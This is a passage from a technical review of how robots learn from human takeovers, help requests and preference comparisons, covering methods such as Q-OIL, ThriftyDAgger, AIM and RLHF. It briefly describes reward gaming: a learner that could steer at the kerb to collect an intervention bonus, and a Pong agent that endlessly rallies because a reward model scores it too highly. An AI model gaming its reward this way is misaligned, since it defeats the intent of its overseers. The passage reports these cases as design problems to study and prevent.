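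People who supervise robots also seem to judge a stretch of behaviour. In *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot arm as it learned three pick-and-place and assembly tasks. The 24 training runs produced about 200,000 transitions, each recording one action and its result. The researchers also trained a reference policy for each task, along with an estimate, V, of how close any situation was to success. If the best possible play would reach the goal in d steps, V is about 0.99 to the power d.

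People took over after the robot's progress, measured as the change in V over the preceding steps, had levelled off or turned negative. This was true of all eight participants and all three tasks. By the reference estimates, the robot's actions when people took over were about as good as at other times, so people do not seem to have been reacting to single bad actions. The set-up may partly explain the result. According to the paper, participants stepped in when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress. If the researchers told them to do so, the result is weaker evidence about what people do unprompted.

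People's expectations of a robot also seem to affect when they correct it. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 60 people supervise a physical robot arm that placed coloured shapes into matching holes. Left alone, the arm would have succeeded in 75% of attempts for half of the participants (the good robot) and in 25% for the rest (the poor robot). People corrected the good robot earlier than the poor one, unless its movements hid where it was going, although the researchers had expected people to trust it and correct it late. People missed 2.8% of the good robot's failures, against 11.3% of the poor robot's, but they also corrected 9.8% of the attempts in which the good robot would have succeeded, against 2.0% for the poor robot. Wang and colleagues suggest that people hold a good robot to a high standard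 and give a poor one the benefit of the doubt.

This is a problem for methods that treat silence as approval, such as Expert Intervention Learning. By these rates, about a quarter of the poor robot's uncorrected attempts were failures, compared with about 1% of the good robot's. The paper itself gives 4.1% for the poor robot and 7.1% for the good one, which is hard to reconcile with its other figures. If the calculated shares are right, silence is least reliable early in training, when the learner performs worst.

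### A simulated teacher that watches for progress

Most simulated teachers react to the current moment. RLIF's usually take over when their own action looks better than the learner's by a set margin. Korkmaz and Bıyık use a smoother version in *MILE*:

P(takeover) = Φ(Q(person's action) − expected Q(robot's action) − c).

Q is the value of an action, c is the effort of stepping in, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the difference into a probability. People step in less often when it takes a lot of effort or when the robot's likely mistake would be harmless.

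In the simulated tests of *MILE*, the teacher decided when to intervene using the same formula the learner used to interpret interventions. This gave the method an advantage it might not have with real people. Korkmaz and Bıyık therefore had ten people supervise a physical robot arm that put a block through a matching hole. Their formula predicted takeovers better than a neural network trained on earlier rounds, and better than always predicting that nobody would step in. However, they acknowledge that the formula considers only the current state, whereas people may wait to see whether the robot recovers.

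Teegavarapu and colleagues' simulated teacher looks back over several steps instead. It takes over with a high probability if

V(now) − V(k steps ago) < δ,

and with a lower probability otherwise. They chose k and δ by searching for the values that best predicted the recorded takeovers, and settled on nine steps and −0.158. The threshold is negative, so a robot that merely stands still doesn't cross it. If the robot was 30 steps from the goal, for example, it would have to fall back to about 54 steps away within nine steps. The fitted rule therefore detects setbacks more than stalls.

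On held-out human data, the rule based on progress predicted takeovers best, but only 17.5% of the moments it flagged were real takeovers. It flagged 60.6% of all takeovers. A rule based on single bad actions scored 11.4% and 44.9% on these measures, and random guessing at the human takeover rate scored 8.4% on both.

A simulated teacher can be poor at predicting individual takeovers and still be useful for choosing between learning methods. The researchers tested this by having four people supervise six methods on two of the simulated tasks, then ranking the methods by final success rate. They repeated the training with each kind of simulated teacher. The progress-based teacher produced the same ranking as the people, a rank correlation of 1, whereas swapping two neighbouring methods would have lowered it to 0.94. The other two teachers matched the human ranking less well. The one that reacted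 to single bad actions favoured HG-DAgger, and the random one favoured HIL-SERL.

All three simulated teachers gave similarly imperfect corrections, so the differences came from when they stepped in. A researcher could therefore pick the wrong method by simulating the wrong timing. But the evidence for the progress-based teacher is one ranking of six methods, two of which were versions of the paper's own method. Both tasks were also among the three whose data was used to fit the rule.

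### Corrections as hints about where to explore

The corrections themselves were often poor. Teegavarapu and colleagues estimated how many steps the robot would need to reach the goal after a person's action, and divided this by the number it would need after the best action, so a perfect action scores 1 and worse actions score higher. Actions in human demonstrations scored 1.91 on average, and corrections scored 3.16. During 83% of takeovers the robot approached the goal more slowly than the reference policy would have, and during 30% it ended up further away. Even so, the person's action was better than the robot's in 52% to 70% of cases, depending on the participant. The reference estimates may also make a sound strategy look worse than it was if the reference policy rarely tried it.

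People also corrected the robot towards solutions it did not end up using. For example, a supervisor may pick up an object from the left while the learner is getting better at picking it up from the right. If the learner has to copy the supervisor, it gets examples of two incompatible strategies. *Q-OIL* therefore treats a correction as a hint about which actions to try. It adds a small bonus to the reward at every step of a takeover, and the reward for finishing the task determines which actions the learner keeps.

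In ordinary reinforcement learning, this bonus could teach the car to steer at the kerb so that someone takes over, because the value of an action includes the value of what follows. Suppose each of the driver's 20 frames earns a bonus of 0.025, the amount used in the simulations, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. The takeover is then worth about 0.46 when it begins, which adds about 0.45 to the value of steering at the kerb in the frame just before it.

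*Q-OIL* prevents this by keeping two estimates of value, which it adjusts towards different targets:

- task value: r + γ Q_task(s′, a′)
- optimistic value: r + bonus + γ Q_task(s′, a′)

Here r is the task reward. The learner picks actions mainly by the optimistic value, but both estimates look ahead using the task value, which contains no bonus. Each of the driver's 20 frames gains 0.025, and the frames before them gain nothing. The bonus matters less as takeovers become rarer and make up a smaller share of the stored experience. A weak copying term also pulls the policy towards the person's actions.

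*Q-OIL* did best when the four people supervised the simulated arm, and it needed fewer interventions. HIL-SERL and RLIF failed to learn within the 8,000 to 12,000 steps allowed. The researchers also used *Q-OIL* to improve a large pretrained model that controlled two physical arms. The model then put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 50% of 30 attempts, while a version without the bonus never did. It succeeded at pouring coffee beans from a test tube 70% of the time, compared with 30% without the bonus, but over only ten attempts.

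The advantage depends on imperfect corrections. When the researchers simulated a teacher who always succeeded, most methods learned quickly and HG-DAgger was competitive, so tests with such a teacher would have hidden most of the difference. *ROVE* (2026), which trains humanoid robots, likewise treats takeovers as data of mixed quality, because such complex machines are hard to control remotely.

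### One drift and three takeovers

A correction can be perfect and still come too late to teach the most useful lesson. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, describe when a teacher steps in with a running total. The teacher adds up the cost c of the learner's errors over the last w steps and takes over when

Σ c(s, a) > α.

The tolerance α is low for an attentive teacher and higher for one who is distracted or trusts the learner to recover by itself.

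Suppose the drifting car starts 60 centimetres from the kerb and gets one centimetre closer with every frame. Its error in each frame is its distance from where it should be, in centimetres, and the driver adds up the last 30 frames. Three drivers with different tolerances would take over at these moments:

| Tolerance α | Takeover | Gap to the kerb | What the driver demonstrates |
|---|---|---|---|
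| 50 | second 5 | 50 cm | A small correction to a slight drift |
| 450 | second 7 | 30 cm | A firm turn back towards the lane |
| 1,200 | second 9.5 | 5 cm | A swerve to avoid the kerb |

The third driver's car is also 50 centimetres from the kerb at one point in the recovery, but by then it is heading back to the middle of the lane and the driver is straightening the wheel. The recording has no label for a car at that distance that is still heading towards the kerb. A learner that copies only the driver's frames, as in HG-DAgger, isn't taught to stop drifting at second four. It learns to swerve at second 9.5, and people have to keep taking over until one of them does so early enough to show how to stop the drift.

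Zhu and colleagues tested this on Humanoid, a simulated walking figure. It is too hard for a person to control, so a program acted as the teacher. They trained HG-DAgger on three datasets of the same size that differed in how late the teacher had stepped in:

| Delay in the data | Reward | Termination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 4,165 | 2.14 |
| Average | 3,714 | 4.33 |
| High | 3,343 | 6.69 |

Late takeovers made the learner worse in this test, although they cover more dangerous situations and so might be expected to make it more robust. The teacher was a program that could measure exactly how far each of the learner's actions was from its own. This makes the comparison well controlled, but the program lacked the variability of real teachers.

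### How ratings of delay become a cost

Expert Intervention Learning marks a fixed stretch before each takeover as bad. With long delays, that stretch contains both harmless actions and the mistake that led to the takeover. Zhu and colleagues' method, Learning from Delayed Interventions, instead asks the teacher how late each takeover was. The teacher can answer afterwards, on a scale of four:

1. The learner had made a minor mistake.
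2. It had made a serious mistake, such as one that would cause a crash within ten steps.
3. It needed immediate help to avoid a crash or another failure that would end the drive.
4. It had already crashed, or the teacher could no longer prevent the failure.

These ratings serve as rough values of α and allow comparisons between stretches of driving. Suppose one stretch ended in a takeover rated 3, so its total cost was above 3. Another passed without a takeover while the driver's tolerance was 2, so its total cost was at most 2, and the first stretch must have had the higher cost. If the driver's tolerance during the second stretch had been 4, its cost could have been anything up to 4, and the method could not rank the two.

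The learner fits a cost function to these comparisons with the Bradley-Terry formula, using total costs in place of total scores. A single comparison does not show which frame led to the takeover, but if an action often appears in stretches that end in takeovers and rarely in others, its estimated cost rises. The researchers also add random errors to the teacher's recorded actions and train the cost function to output the size of each error. They then train the policy to copy the teacher where the teacher drove and to choose actions with low estimated cost everywhere else.

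In the drifting car, this gives the learner a reason to avoid the approach to the kerb even though nobody demonstrated an early correction. But Zhu and colleagues don't account for errors before the window. If the takeover happens at second 9.5, a 30-frame window covers the drift only from second 6.5. The learner would need earlier takeovers or a longer window to learn that the first two and a half seconds of the drift were also a mistake.

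People supervised the learner in three simple traffic simulations. Distance is in the simulator's own units, and a drive ends if the car crashes, leaves the road or drives on the wrong side.

| Task and measure | Learning from Delayed Interventions | HG-DAgger | Expert Intervention Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, distance | 928 | 510 | 130 |
| Highway, termination rate | 0.34 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
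| Roundabout, completion rate | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Roundabout, termination rate | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| Intersection, completion rate | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Intersection, termination rate | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.44 |

The gain was largest on the Highway task, for which the researchers collected more than 2,200 takeovers, the most in any of their experiments. Some of the delay in taking over was deliberate, because the researchers asked the teacher to tolerate larger errors as the policy improved. But people were also late unintentionally, either because they did not react in time or because they waited to see whether the car would recover.

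The ratings took the teacher extra effort, but they improved the policy. When the researchers used the tolerance they had asked for instead of the teacher's own rating, the distance travelled on the Highway task fell from 928 to 706 units and the termination rate rose from 0.34 to 0.58. That policy still did better than HG-DAgger. The researchers also tried putting the effort into ordinary preference labels, with people comparing 2,200 pairs of clips. The policy trained on those labels travelled only 513 units, about as far as HG-DAgger's.

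Learning from Delayed Interventions earned a reward of 3,863 on Humanoid with high-delay data. That recovers a little over 60% of the difference between HG-DAgger with high-delay data and HG-DAgger with low-delay data, so prompt interventions still worked better than correcting for late ones.

A team can also tell its teachers when to step in. In experiments with physical robots, *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) found that the timing of interventions significantly affected how well HIL-SERL and a similar method learned. Its protocol starts with three to five episodes in which the operator completes the task. The operator then lets the robot explore, even when it goes badly wrong. If it goes wrong twice in the same place, the operator steps in at the earliest point of the error in the next episode. The correction covers the start of the mistake, but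 the operator has to let the robot fail twice, which is not an option with a car on a real street. One operator did all the online training, and the paper acknowledges that people can't follow the protocol strictly.

### What the moment of a correction reveals

If people step in for a reason, the timing may also help a robot work out what they want. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, tested this on 3,585 corrections from 120 people who supervised a physical arm as it placed shapes into coloured holes. They first trained a model to predict when someone would step in, given the robot's path and the correct hole. They then used it in reverse:

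P(goal | time of takeover, path) ∝ P(time of takeover | goal, path).

For example, suppose the arm is clearly heading for the blue hole and someone grabs it early. An early grab would be likely if the shape belonged in the red hole and unlikely if it belonged in the blue one, so the timing is evidence for red.

Timing helped the robot guess the goal at the start of a correction. Combining it with where the person grabbed the arm and the direction of their first movement gave better guesses than using timing alone or location and direction alone. But this was true only for corrections made in the first 90% of the robot's path. Many people waited until the very end, and when their corrections were included, adding timing made the guesses worse than using location and direction alone. Timing didn't help once the correction was over, because people usually let go of the arm very close to the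 right hole.

The prediction model complicates the finding that people watch for progress. It used seven features of the robot's motion and predicted takeovers better when distance to the goal was left out. Wang and colleagues think people pay more attention to whether the robot moves efficiently and in the expected direction. The tasks may explain the difference. Teegavarapu and colleagues' robot was still learning and could get stuck, while Wang and colleagues' arm followed a planned path to a hole or a spot nearby, so its distance to the goal may have revealed little until late in the movement.

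In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) took 876 corrections from the same research and turned the moments before each takeover into comparisons. One version assumed that the robot's behaviour gets steadily worse until the person steps in. Another assumed that it first improves and then gets worse. The first version forecast takeovers best, with an average error of about 0.94 seconds against 1.11 for the second in the tests they used to choose the settings. Comparing the corrected path step by step with the path it replaced worked particularly well for inferring the goal.

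A model that combined both kinds of comparison did well on both tasks, including with people who were not in its training data, but it was not significantly better on either than the model that assumed a steady decline. Wang and Fitzgerald did not use the learned values to train a robot, so it is still unclear whether better forecasts of when people will step in would mean they need to step in less often.

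## Robots that decide when to ask for help

When a driver takes over late, it is often because they noticed the problem late. A learner that can detect its own uncertainty can ask for help sooner, so the driver doesn't have to watch constantly. In *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy*, Chernova and Veloso (2009) combined such requests with corrections the teacher makes without being asked, and measured what each contributed.

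The learner drove a simulated car along a busy highway at 60 miles an hour, past cars travelling at 20 to 40. It couldn't brake, so at each step it could only stay in its lane or move one lane to the left or right. Its inputs were its own lane and a noisy measure of the distance to the nearest car in each of the three traffic lanes.

The learner paused and asked for a demonstration if a situation was unfamiliar or if its confidence in its chosen action was no higher than a threshold. A situation counted as unfamiliar if its distance from the nearest demonstrated example was more than three times the usual distance between neighbouring examples. The learner set the confidence threshold by testing itself on demonstrations it hadn't trained on and averaging its confidence in the answers it got wrong. For example, if it had wrongly chosen "left" three times, with confidences of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7,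 it would ask whenever it was about to move left with a confidence of 0.6 or less.

The teacher could also correct the learner at any time. The learner attached each correction to the situation in which it had made the decision, not the one it was in when the teacher reacted. If the car was already too close to the one in front, the teacher could show that it should have changed lanes earlier.

| Who chose the demonstrations | Demonstrations needed | Time in contact with other cars |
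|---|---|---|
| Teacher, guessing what would help | 1,300 | 2.7% |
| Learner, one fixed threshold | 1,008 | 3.8% |
| Learner, a separate threshold for each decision boundary | 504 | 1.9% |
| Teacher, correcting mistakes | 547 | 0% |
| Learner's requests and teacher's corrections | 703 | 0% |

These totals include the 300 examples, about a minute of ordinary driving, that all five learners started with. The teacher who had to guess needed the most examples, even though she could watch the learner between demonstrations. Someone recording a fixed dataset would have had less information to work from.

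In the combined method, requests produced 83% of the demonstrations, most of them in the first few minutes, when nearly everything was new to the learner. But learners that relied on requests alone kept hitting other cars, typically by merging too close and touching a bumper. They were confident in those moves, so they had stopped asking for help. In the combined method, teachers corrected these errors, and corrections made up 73% of the last 100 demonstrations.

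Corrections alone needed about 150 fewer demonstrations than the combination. However, the learner had 278 collisions during training, compared with 188 for the combination, and the teacher needed the simulator to run at less than half speed to correct it accurately. The only teacher was one of the authors. The simulator also stopped during each request, which a car on a real street can't do.

### What the learner measures before it asks

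In *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zhang and Cho (2016) train a second network to predict whether the learner's steering differs from the expert's by more than a set limit. If it predicts a larger difference, their method, SafeDAgger, gives the expert control and keeps those frames for training. Steering ranged from −1 to 1, and a limit of 0.05 marked about a fifth of the initial training frames as unsafe. The second network's task is easier than the learner's because it only has to recognise a sharp bend or heavy traffic, not steer through it.

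Zhang and Cho compared SafeDAgger with ordinary DAgger in a racing simulator, using a rule-based program as the expert. They gave each method 70,000 new training frames over three rounds. DAgger's frames were a random sample of those its learner had encountered, while SafeDAgger used frames that its second network had flagged. SafeDAgger's policy improved much faster and drove without error after the third round. Even a policy trained only on recordings completed its laps if it could hand control to the expert, which it did 7% of the time on an empty road and 11% in traffic.

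How much a robot can safely differ from an expert depends on what it is doing. Its hand can move quite differently from the expert's in open air, but not when it is about to grasp something. A single limit on that difference is therefore too strict in some situations and too loose in others.

*EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) adds a measure of doubt, which is how much the networks in an ensemble disagree. The learner acts only if its networks roughly agree and their average action is close to the expert's. Checking the second condition requires the expert's action, so the full rule makes training safer without saving much of the expert's time. However, a learner can measure doubt without the expert and use it to decide when to ask for help.

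Menda and colleagues compared the two conditions on a simulated pendulum, setting the limits so that each let the learner act in the same number of situations. The limit on doubt kept the learner close to situations for which it had labels. The limit on the difference from the expert also let it act in scattered and often dangerous situations where the learner and expert agreed by chance. The limit on doubt alone also worked better on a simulated running figure.

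Disagreement among the networks is a good warning sign as long as the dangerous situations are the unfamiliar ones. This is usually true if the expert stays well away from danger, because dangerous situations are then missing from the data. But some tasks have a difficult step that the expert performs every time, such as fitting a ring over a peg. The networks are trained on many examples of this step, so they may all agree even though a small error is enough to make the robot fail.

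Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, therefore have the robot ask if a situation is either novel or risky. Novelty is again the disagreement within an ensemble. Risk is

risk = 1 − Q(s, a),

where Q estimates the probability that the robot will reach its goal after action a in situation s, discounted for the time it will take. With a discount factor of 0.99, a robot that is certain to finish in 30 steps has a risk of 0.26. If it has only an even chance of finishing then, and otherwise never does, the risk is 0.63. When the ring is stuck against the side of the peg, the networks may agree on the next movement, but the risk is high.

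### Setting the threshold from the teacher's time

ThriftyDAgger sets its thresholds from the share of steps at which the teacher is willing to be asked for help. Suppose the learning car records ten frames a second and its driver accepts requests on 0.1% of them, or one every 100 seconds. The car has stored 10,000 frames of its own driving, about 17 minutes. It computes the novelty of each frame and sets the threshold so that only ten frames exceed it. It sets a threshold for risk in the same way, then asks for help whenever either value exceeds its threshold.

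If the ten most novel frames and the ten riskiest frames don't overlap, 20 frames exceed a threshold. The driver could then receive a request every 50 seconds, twice as often as agreed. To keep to the agreed rate, the engineers would have to set each threshold so that only 0.05% of frames exceed it. The rate also drifts when the car's driving changes, so the car has to recompute the thresholds as it learns.

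Hoque and colleagues set a 1% budget for help requests from a simulated robot arm that had to fit a ring over a peg. Novelty triggered a request on 1.15% of steps and risk on 0.79%. Each rate is close to the budget, but together they total nearly twice the budget.

The budget limits how often the robot asks for help, but not how long the person stays in control. The robot gets control back only when its proposed action is close to the person's and its risk is below the median for the times it has been in control. This avoids rapid switching but makes takeovers long. In successful training episodes, the person took 43.6 actions on average and the robot took 60.0. The person was therefore in control for 42% of the steps, even though the budget for requests was 1%, compared with 17% under HG-DAgger.

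The robot trained with ThriftyDAgger succeeded without help in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 57 for HG-DAgger and 24 for SafeDAgger. Removing either the novelty rule or the risk rule reduced this to 49. Behaviour cloning succeeded in 24, even with extra recorded data equal to the average number of human actions used by the interactive methods. But ThriftyDAgger used far more than that average, so part of its lead may come from having more human data.

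On a physical surgical robot that had to route a cable around four pegs without help, ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts, HG-DAgger in 10 and behaviour cloning in none. Both interactive methods succeeded every time when the robot could get help. The difference between 12 and 10 is too small to favour either method. They used similar amounts of human control on this task, but ThriftyDAgger did not need a person to decide when to step in.

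### Learning when the expert would take over

A percentile makes sure that the robot asks about its most doubtful situations, but those may not be the ones in which an expert would step in. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, train a value function to predict this instead. Their method, AIM, starts with two drives in which the expert watches and takes over freely. For each frame in which the expert drove, training adjusts the values as follows:

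- Q(s, expert's action) moves towards −1.
- Q(s, learner's action) moves towards +1 if it differs from the expert's action by more than a set amount.

Suppose the driver steered three degrees left at second five, where the learner would still go straight. The value of going straight then rises towards +1. Once the learner also steers left there, its action no longer counts as different from the driver's, and the value of that action falls.

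A second part of the training moves each action's value towards 0.99 times the highest value in the next situation. If a takeover is likely ten steps ahead, where the value is 1, the current value can be about 0.90, so the learner can ask for help before it makes the mistake. Without this part, the learner's success rate in a driving test fell from 82% to 57%.

The learner asks for help when the value of its intended action is above the 95th percentile of the values for its past driving. Requests become rarer only if the situations the car now meets have lower values than those from its past driving. If every value fell by the same amount, the threshold would fall by that amount too, and requests would be just as frequent.

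While the expert drives, the learner keeps proposing actions. It regains control when the squared difference between its action and the expert's is no larger than its average over the expert's data. For example, if that average is 4 square degrees, the driver can let go once the learner's proposed steering angle is within two degrees of the driver's.

Cai and colleagues compared AIM with other methods in a driving simulator and in a grid of rooms where the learner had to open doors to reach a goal. Each method could use up to 2,000 steps of the expert's attention. With HG-DAgger, every step the expert watched counted towards this limit. With methods in which the learner asks for help, only the expert's own actions counted.

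| Method | Driving: success | Driving: expert actions | Rooms: success | Rooms: expert actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | 82% | 1,900 | 63% | 400 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 58% | 2,000 | 42% | 2,000 |
| EnsembleDAgger | 60% | 2,000 | 38% | 2,000 |
| HG-DAgger | 61% | 900 | 20% | 200 |
| Behaviour cloning | 33% | 2,000 | 1% | 2,000 |

In the rooms, AIM used a fifth as many expert actions as ThriftyDAgger, and the expert controlled 9% of all steps instead of 27%. In the driving test, AIM used nearly as many expert actions as ThriftyDAgger, and the expert controlled a slightly larger share of the steps, 24% against 21%. But AIM produced a much better policy there for about the same effort, with a success rate close to the expert's own 84%. These figures come from the best version of the policy in each of five runs, so they probably overstate the performance of all the methods that were still fluctuating.

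Cai and colleagues also discarded the two opening drives and trained a new policy on the remaining requested actions, without further interaction. It did about as well as a policy trained on data from an expert who had watched constantly. The examples were therefore useful for training a policy other than the one that requested them, although the test doesn't show whether a different kind of network could use them equally well.

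### When uncertainty and the expert disagree

Two of the simulated drives show that ensemble disagreement can be a poor guide to when a learner needs help. In one, the car ahead suddenly turned right and the expert took over, but disagreement had not risen enough to trigger a request for help. In the other, a more skilled learner was handling a curve well and the expert left it alone, but disagreement was high enough to trigger a request. AIM's value function matched the expert's decision both times.

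On a simpler course with traffic cones and a roadblock, AIM asked for help only near these obstacles after 2,000 training steps and had stopped asking by 4,000. ThriftyDAgger was still asking at both obstacles after 4,000 steps.

The paper's experiments used trained networks as the expert, although it describes the expert as human. In the opening drives, these networks took over whenever their action differed from the learner's by more than a set amount. AIM's training assumes this same rule, which gives it an advantage. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that real supervisors seem to react to lost progress instead. The comparison is therefore good evidence that an ensemble can miss a departure from the expert's driving, but weaker evidence that AIM can predict when a person would take over.

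### Confident mistakes and tired teachers

A learner that is confidently wrong doesn't ask for help, which is the most serious weakness of relying on requests. Unless someone corrects it, it gets no label that could lower its confidence. Chernova and Veloso describe demonstrations that form a ring around an empty area. Many classifiers would be most confident in the middle, where they have no data. A rule that makes the learner ask when a situation is far from earlier examples catches this error, but it misses errors in familiar situations, such as merging too close to another car. Menda and colleagues acknowledge that a limit on the learner's doubt still allows arbitrarily large errors in situations it knows well.

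A teacher who watches all the time can catch such errors, but Zhang and Cho note that labelling every moment easily exhausts a human driver. In a study by Hoque and colleagues, ten people who each supervised three simulated robots at once found deciding for themselves when to step in more frustrating and mentally demanding than waiting for ThriftyDAgger's requests. SafeDAgger also frustrated them. It led to 22 interventions per session, compared with about eight for ThriftyDAgger, so requests spare the teacher only if they are infrequent.

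*Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training* (Amir, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) measured this trade-off in the video game Pac-Man, with a trained program as the teacher. The learner got rewards from the game and a limited number of instructions from the teacher on which move to make. The teacher's best strategy depended on how much was at stake, measured as the gap in expected score between the best and worst moves. The teacher gave advice when the gap was more than 200 points and the learner was about to choose a different move from the teacher's.

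After 200 games of training with this strategy, the learner averaged 3,056 points. The next best strategy averaged 2,688, in a comparison of several where either the teacher or the learner chose when help was given. But the top-scoring strategy required the teacher to check 72,382 situations, while those in which the learner asked for help required at most 6,359.

Amir and colleagues then combined the two. The learner called for attention when it estimated the gap at more than 50 points, and the teacher decided whether to give advice. After giving advice, the teacher kept watching until the learner needed no more. The learner scored about as well as with constant watching, and the teacher checked 11% fewer situations (64,711), but teaching lasted 50 games longer. The saving rose to about 92,000 situations when the learner had first practised alone for 300 games instead of 100, because it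 could better judge what was at stake.

The learner's uncertainty was a poor reason to call the teacher. In one version, the learner called when the gap between its best and worst moves was less than 30 points. If four moves are worth 310, 305, 300 and 295 points, it calls, although the worst move is worth only 15 points less than the best. If a ghost is close and the moves are worth 400 and 100, it doesn't call. A learner that called at random half the time did better than this version, and better than one that called in unfamiliar situations. Amir and colleagues expect uncertainty and unfamiliarity to work better in tasks where mistakes are easy to undo, such as mapping new terrain.

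Another learner trained in a version of the game without power pellets, the items that let Pac-Man eat ghosts for a short time. When the pellets returned, it kept ignoring them and did not improve by practising alone, but it improved quickly with a teacher's advice. The unfamiliarity rule did relatively better here because situations near a pellet looked new to the learner, but asking for help based on what was at stake still worked best.

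### Progress as a reason to ask

A robot can also ask for help when the task is going badly, even if its policy is confident. In *Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2026), a separate model estimates progress on a scale from 0 to 1, using the camera images and the instruction, such as "stack the red block on top of the blue block". The robot asks a person to take over if the estimate falls sharply over a short period or stops rising over a longer one.

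To detect this, the method calculates the rank correlation between progress and time, which is +1 if progress always rises and −1 if it always falls. Suppose a robot drops a block and its progress falls from 0.60 to 0.55, 0.42 and then 0.30. The correlation is −1 and the total drop is 0.30. The correlation is also −1 if progress only slips from 0.600 to 0.599 and then 0.598, so the short-term rule also requires a minimum drop. The long-term rule detects a robot that keeps missing the same grasp.

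This method is closer to how people supervised robots in the studies of takeovers, and it doesn't depend on the policy's own confidence. In simulation, at its best settings, it distinguished failed from successful attempts with a balanced accuracy of at least 96% on each of four tasks. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures the method flagged and the share of successes it left alone. No rival method, including ThriftyDAgger's rules, did consistently as well.

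The researchers then used settings chosen in simulation on a real robot arm, with a person taking over by remote control. The four tasks included stacking blocks and moving a slice of bread from a toaster to a bowl. In most comparisons, the method succeeded more often than the other methods and improved more for the human effort involved, without new tuning for each task. However, the robot asks for help only after its progress falls or stalls, which is soon enough when it drops a block but may be too late when a car is about to hit the kerb.

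All of these rules assume that help will be useful. *Physical AI* points out that threshold rules are only as good as the estimates they use, and most of those estimates concern the robot, not the person. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, also predict how much a person's help will achieve. Their robot explores tunnels, and an operator can guide it by marking a point for it to drive to. A simple alarm would go off if the robot moved less than four centimetres in 12 seconds, even if operators had rarely freed it from such a place.

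Jiang and colleagues instead trained the robot's policy for asking on records of 134 simulated missions, with this scheme of rewards:

| What happens after the robot asks | Reward |
|---|---|
| The operator helps and the robot explores new ground | more than 6, rising to 11 with the area gained |
| The operator helps but the robot makes no progress | −1 |
| Nobody helps and the robot stays stuck | +1 |
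| Nobody helps but the robot makes progress by itself | −1 |

A step of progress without a request earns only 1, so the scheme strongly favours asking where help is likely to work. The robot also learns not to ask where help has usually failed. In tests, including a study with a physical robot, Jiang and colleagues found that the learned policy explored more efficiently and raised fewer unnecessary alerts. It helped novice operators without making experts perform worse.

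## Choosing which outputs people compare, from Atari games to language models

A robot that asks for help often has to wait for the answer. People can also compare recordings of what a learner has already done, and then the learner can keep practising while they decide. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents this way to play Atari games and control simulated robots, and researchers later adapted the method to language models. Three processes run side by side:

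1. The policy acts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to earn more of the reward that a reward model predicts.
2. The system picks pairs of clips of the policy's behaviour, each one to two seconds long. A person marks which clip is better, calls a tie or clicks "can't tell".
3. The reward model trains on the comparisons collected so far, and its new predictions go back to the policy.

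The processes all run at the same time. Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison, so each task needed between 30 minutes and five hours of their time, and they judged less than 1% of what the agent did. With 700 comparisons per task, the simulated robots learned nearly as well as they did from the true reward. A one-legged robot also learned to do backflips, a task for which nobody had written a reward function, from 900 comparisons collected in under an hour.

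The reward model predicts people's choices with the Bradley-Terry formula, with one change. Christiano and colleagues assume that people answer at random 10% of the time, so

P(person picks clip 1) = 0.9 × (Bradley-Terry probability) + 0.05.

Suppose one clip's score is 10 points higher than the other's and the labeller hits the wrong key. The plain formula gives that answer a probability of about one in 22,000 and a penalty of 10, so a single slip could distort the model. With the change, the probability can't fall below 0.05 and the penalty can't exceed 3. This allows for the slips people make even when the better clip is obvious.

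To choose the pairs, the system trains three reward models and draws ten times as many candidate pairs as people will see. It then shows people the pairs for which the models' predictions of the winner differ most. A committee of classifiers picks examples to label in much the same way.

### What fresh clips and chosen clips contributed

Christiano and colleagues then removed one part of the system at a time, using simulated labels. Collecting every comparison at the start of training worked poorly. On Pong, a simple table-tennis game, an agent trained this way sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it repeated the same rally endlessly. This is another case of distribution shift. The reward model had learned only part of what the game rewards from the early clips, and the policy then learned behaviour that the model scored too highly.

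Choosing pairs by disagreement had mixed results, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random. Christiano and colleagues call their rule a crude approximation and suggest choosing each pair by how much the answer is expected to help.

The timing of labels mattered too. The system collected fewer comparisons as training went on, and in the Atari games the planned rate fell to about an eleventh of its initial value by the end. Contractors worked at an uneven pace, and on one robot task progress was irregular because a contractor departed from the schedule. On most of the Atari games, human labels worked about as well as the same number of simulated labels or slightly worse, and often they only matched 40% fewer simulated labels. Christiano and colleagues suggest this may be due to mistakes, inconsistency between contractors, and bursts of labelling that concentrated the comparisons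 on a narrow part of the game.

### Why language-model teams label in batches

A language model's policy picks each next piece of text, and people compare its responses to the same prompt. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), researchers at OpenAI collected comparisons fully online, so that people judged outputs from a model that had already learned from almost all the earlier labels. They needed online collection to get the best summaries. However, their software had to interleave data collection with two kinds of training, and the labelling company had to do significant work to make its quality checks fast enough. They concluded that collecting labels in batches was the right compromise between online collection and a fixed dataset.

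Collecting comparisons in batches leaves time to check the labellers. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), the researchers calculated how often labellers agreed, showed them cases where they had disagreed, and dismissed the weakest labellers. Even so, labellers often disagree. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), about 40 contractors agreed with each other 73% of the time. If they judged independently and each had the same chance of picking the better response, that chance would be about 84%.

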